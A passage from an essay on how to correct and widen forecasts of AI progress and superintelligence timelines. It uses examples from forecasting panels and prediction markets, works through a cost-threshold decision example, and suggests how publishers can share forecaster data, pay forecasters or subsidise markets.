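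Bold forecasts still need correction. Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 would have been more accurate if moved strongly towards almost any panel's forecast. Todd's revenue forecast may also prove too high, in which case moving it towards the superforecasters' much lower one would have helped. Readers in July 2025 could not know that Schmidt's prediction would be one of the successes. Because AI progressed quickly on nearly everything, the panels' many misses may amount to only one or two independent mistakes.

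### Discount the confidence, and check the decision

The best correction is often to keep the central number and widen the range around it. This is the right choice when the only available reference uses the same sources, answers a different question, or has recently been wrong in the direction it would move the number. Large panels often have this last problem when they forecast AI capabilities at the end of 2026. But when two or three rich users have set a market's price on human extinction, the price itself should be moved strongly toward a reference.

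The AI Futures Project's updates show why readers should discount a forecaster's stated confidence separately from the forecast itself. In August 2026, after adding new methods and moving its dates slightly earlier, the group wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it felt "somewhat more confident". Three months later it moved them much earlier still. If the November dates are better, the August change was in the right direction, but the August dates were less settled than the group believed.

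The size of a forecaster's past revisions is a useful minimum for the range around a new forecast. Sentinel's median moved by three years in seven months, so a range of one year either side of the new date would be too narrow to be credible.

A reader who has a range of forecasts can check whether the uncertainty affects the decision. Suppose a government department could spend $10 million on preparations that would save $200 million if superintelligence arrived by the end of 2028. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 10/200, or 5%. The three versions of Sentinel's forecast gave 19%, 16% and 11%, so the department should prepare whichever version it believes, and it doesn't need to settle how much weight to give LEAP. If the preparations cost $30 million, the threshold is 15%, and the decision depends on that weight. It is worth paying for more forecasts or a closer look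 at the panel's record only in the second case.

### What publishers can do

Readers could skip most of this work if publishers showed the forecast data they already have. Sentinel released its five medians only when a reader asked. The AI Futures Project links to its members' individual forecasts, so readers can see who moved and by how much. One extra line could give the number of forecasters, the date of the oldest forecast, each person's answer (without names if necessary) and the range when one person is left out. For a market, the useful figure is the cost of moving the price by ten points.

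Publishers can also pay forecasters, and the sums need not be large. The Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of people to forecast world events, paid each of them $150 for answering a minimum number of questions, regardless of accuracy. At that rate, thirty people would cost $4,500. The project rewarded accuracy with places on a public leaderboard. A publisher who can afford only a few more forecasters will gain most from people who use different sources from the current pool.

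A publisher who relies on a market can subsidise trading, which makes a false price more expensive to create and more profitable to correct. Under Hanson's scoring rule, the market maker's maximum loss on a question that starts at 50% is about 3.1 times the cost of pushing the price from 50% to 60%. A publisher who wants that push to cost $1,000 must be ready to lose up to about $3,100. But a subsidised market with no informed traders will stay near its opening price, so part of the budget may be better spent on finding people who know the subject.
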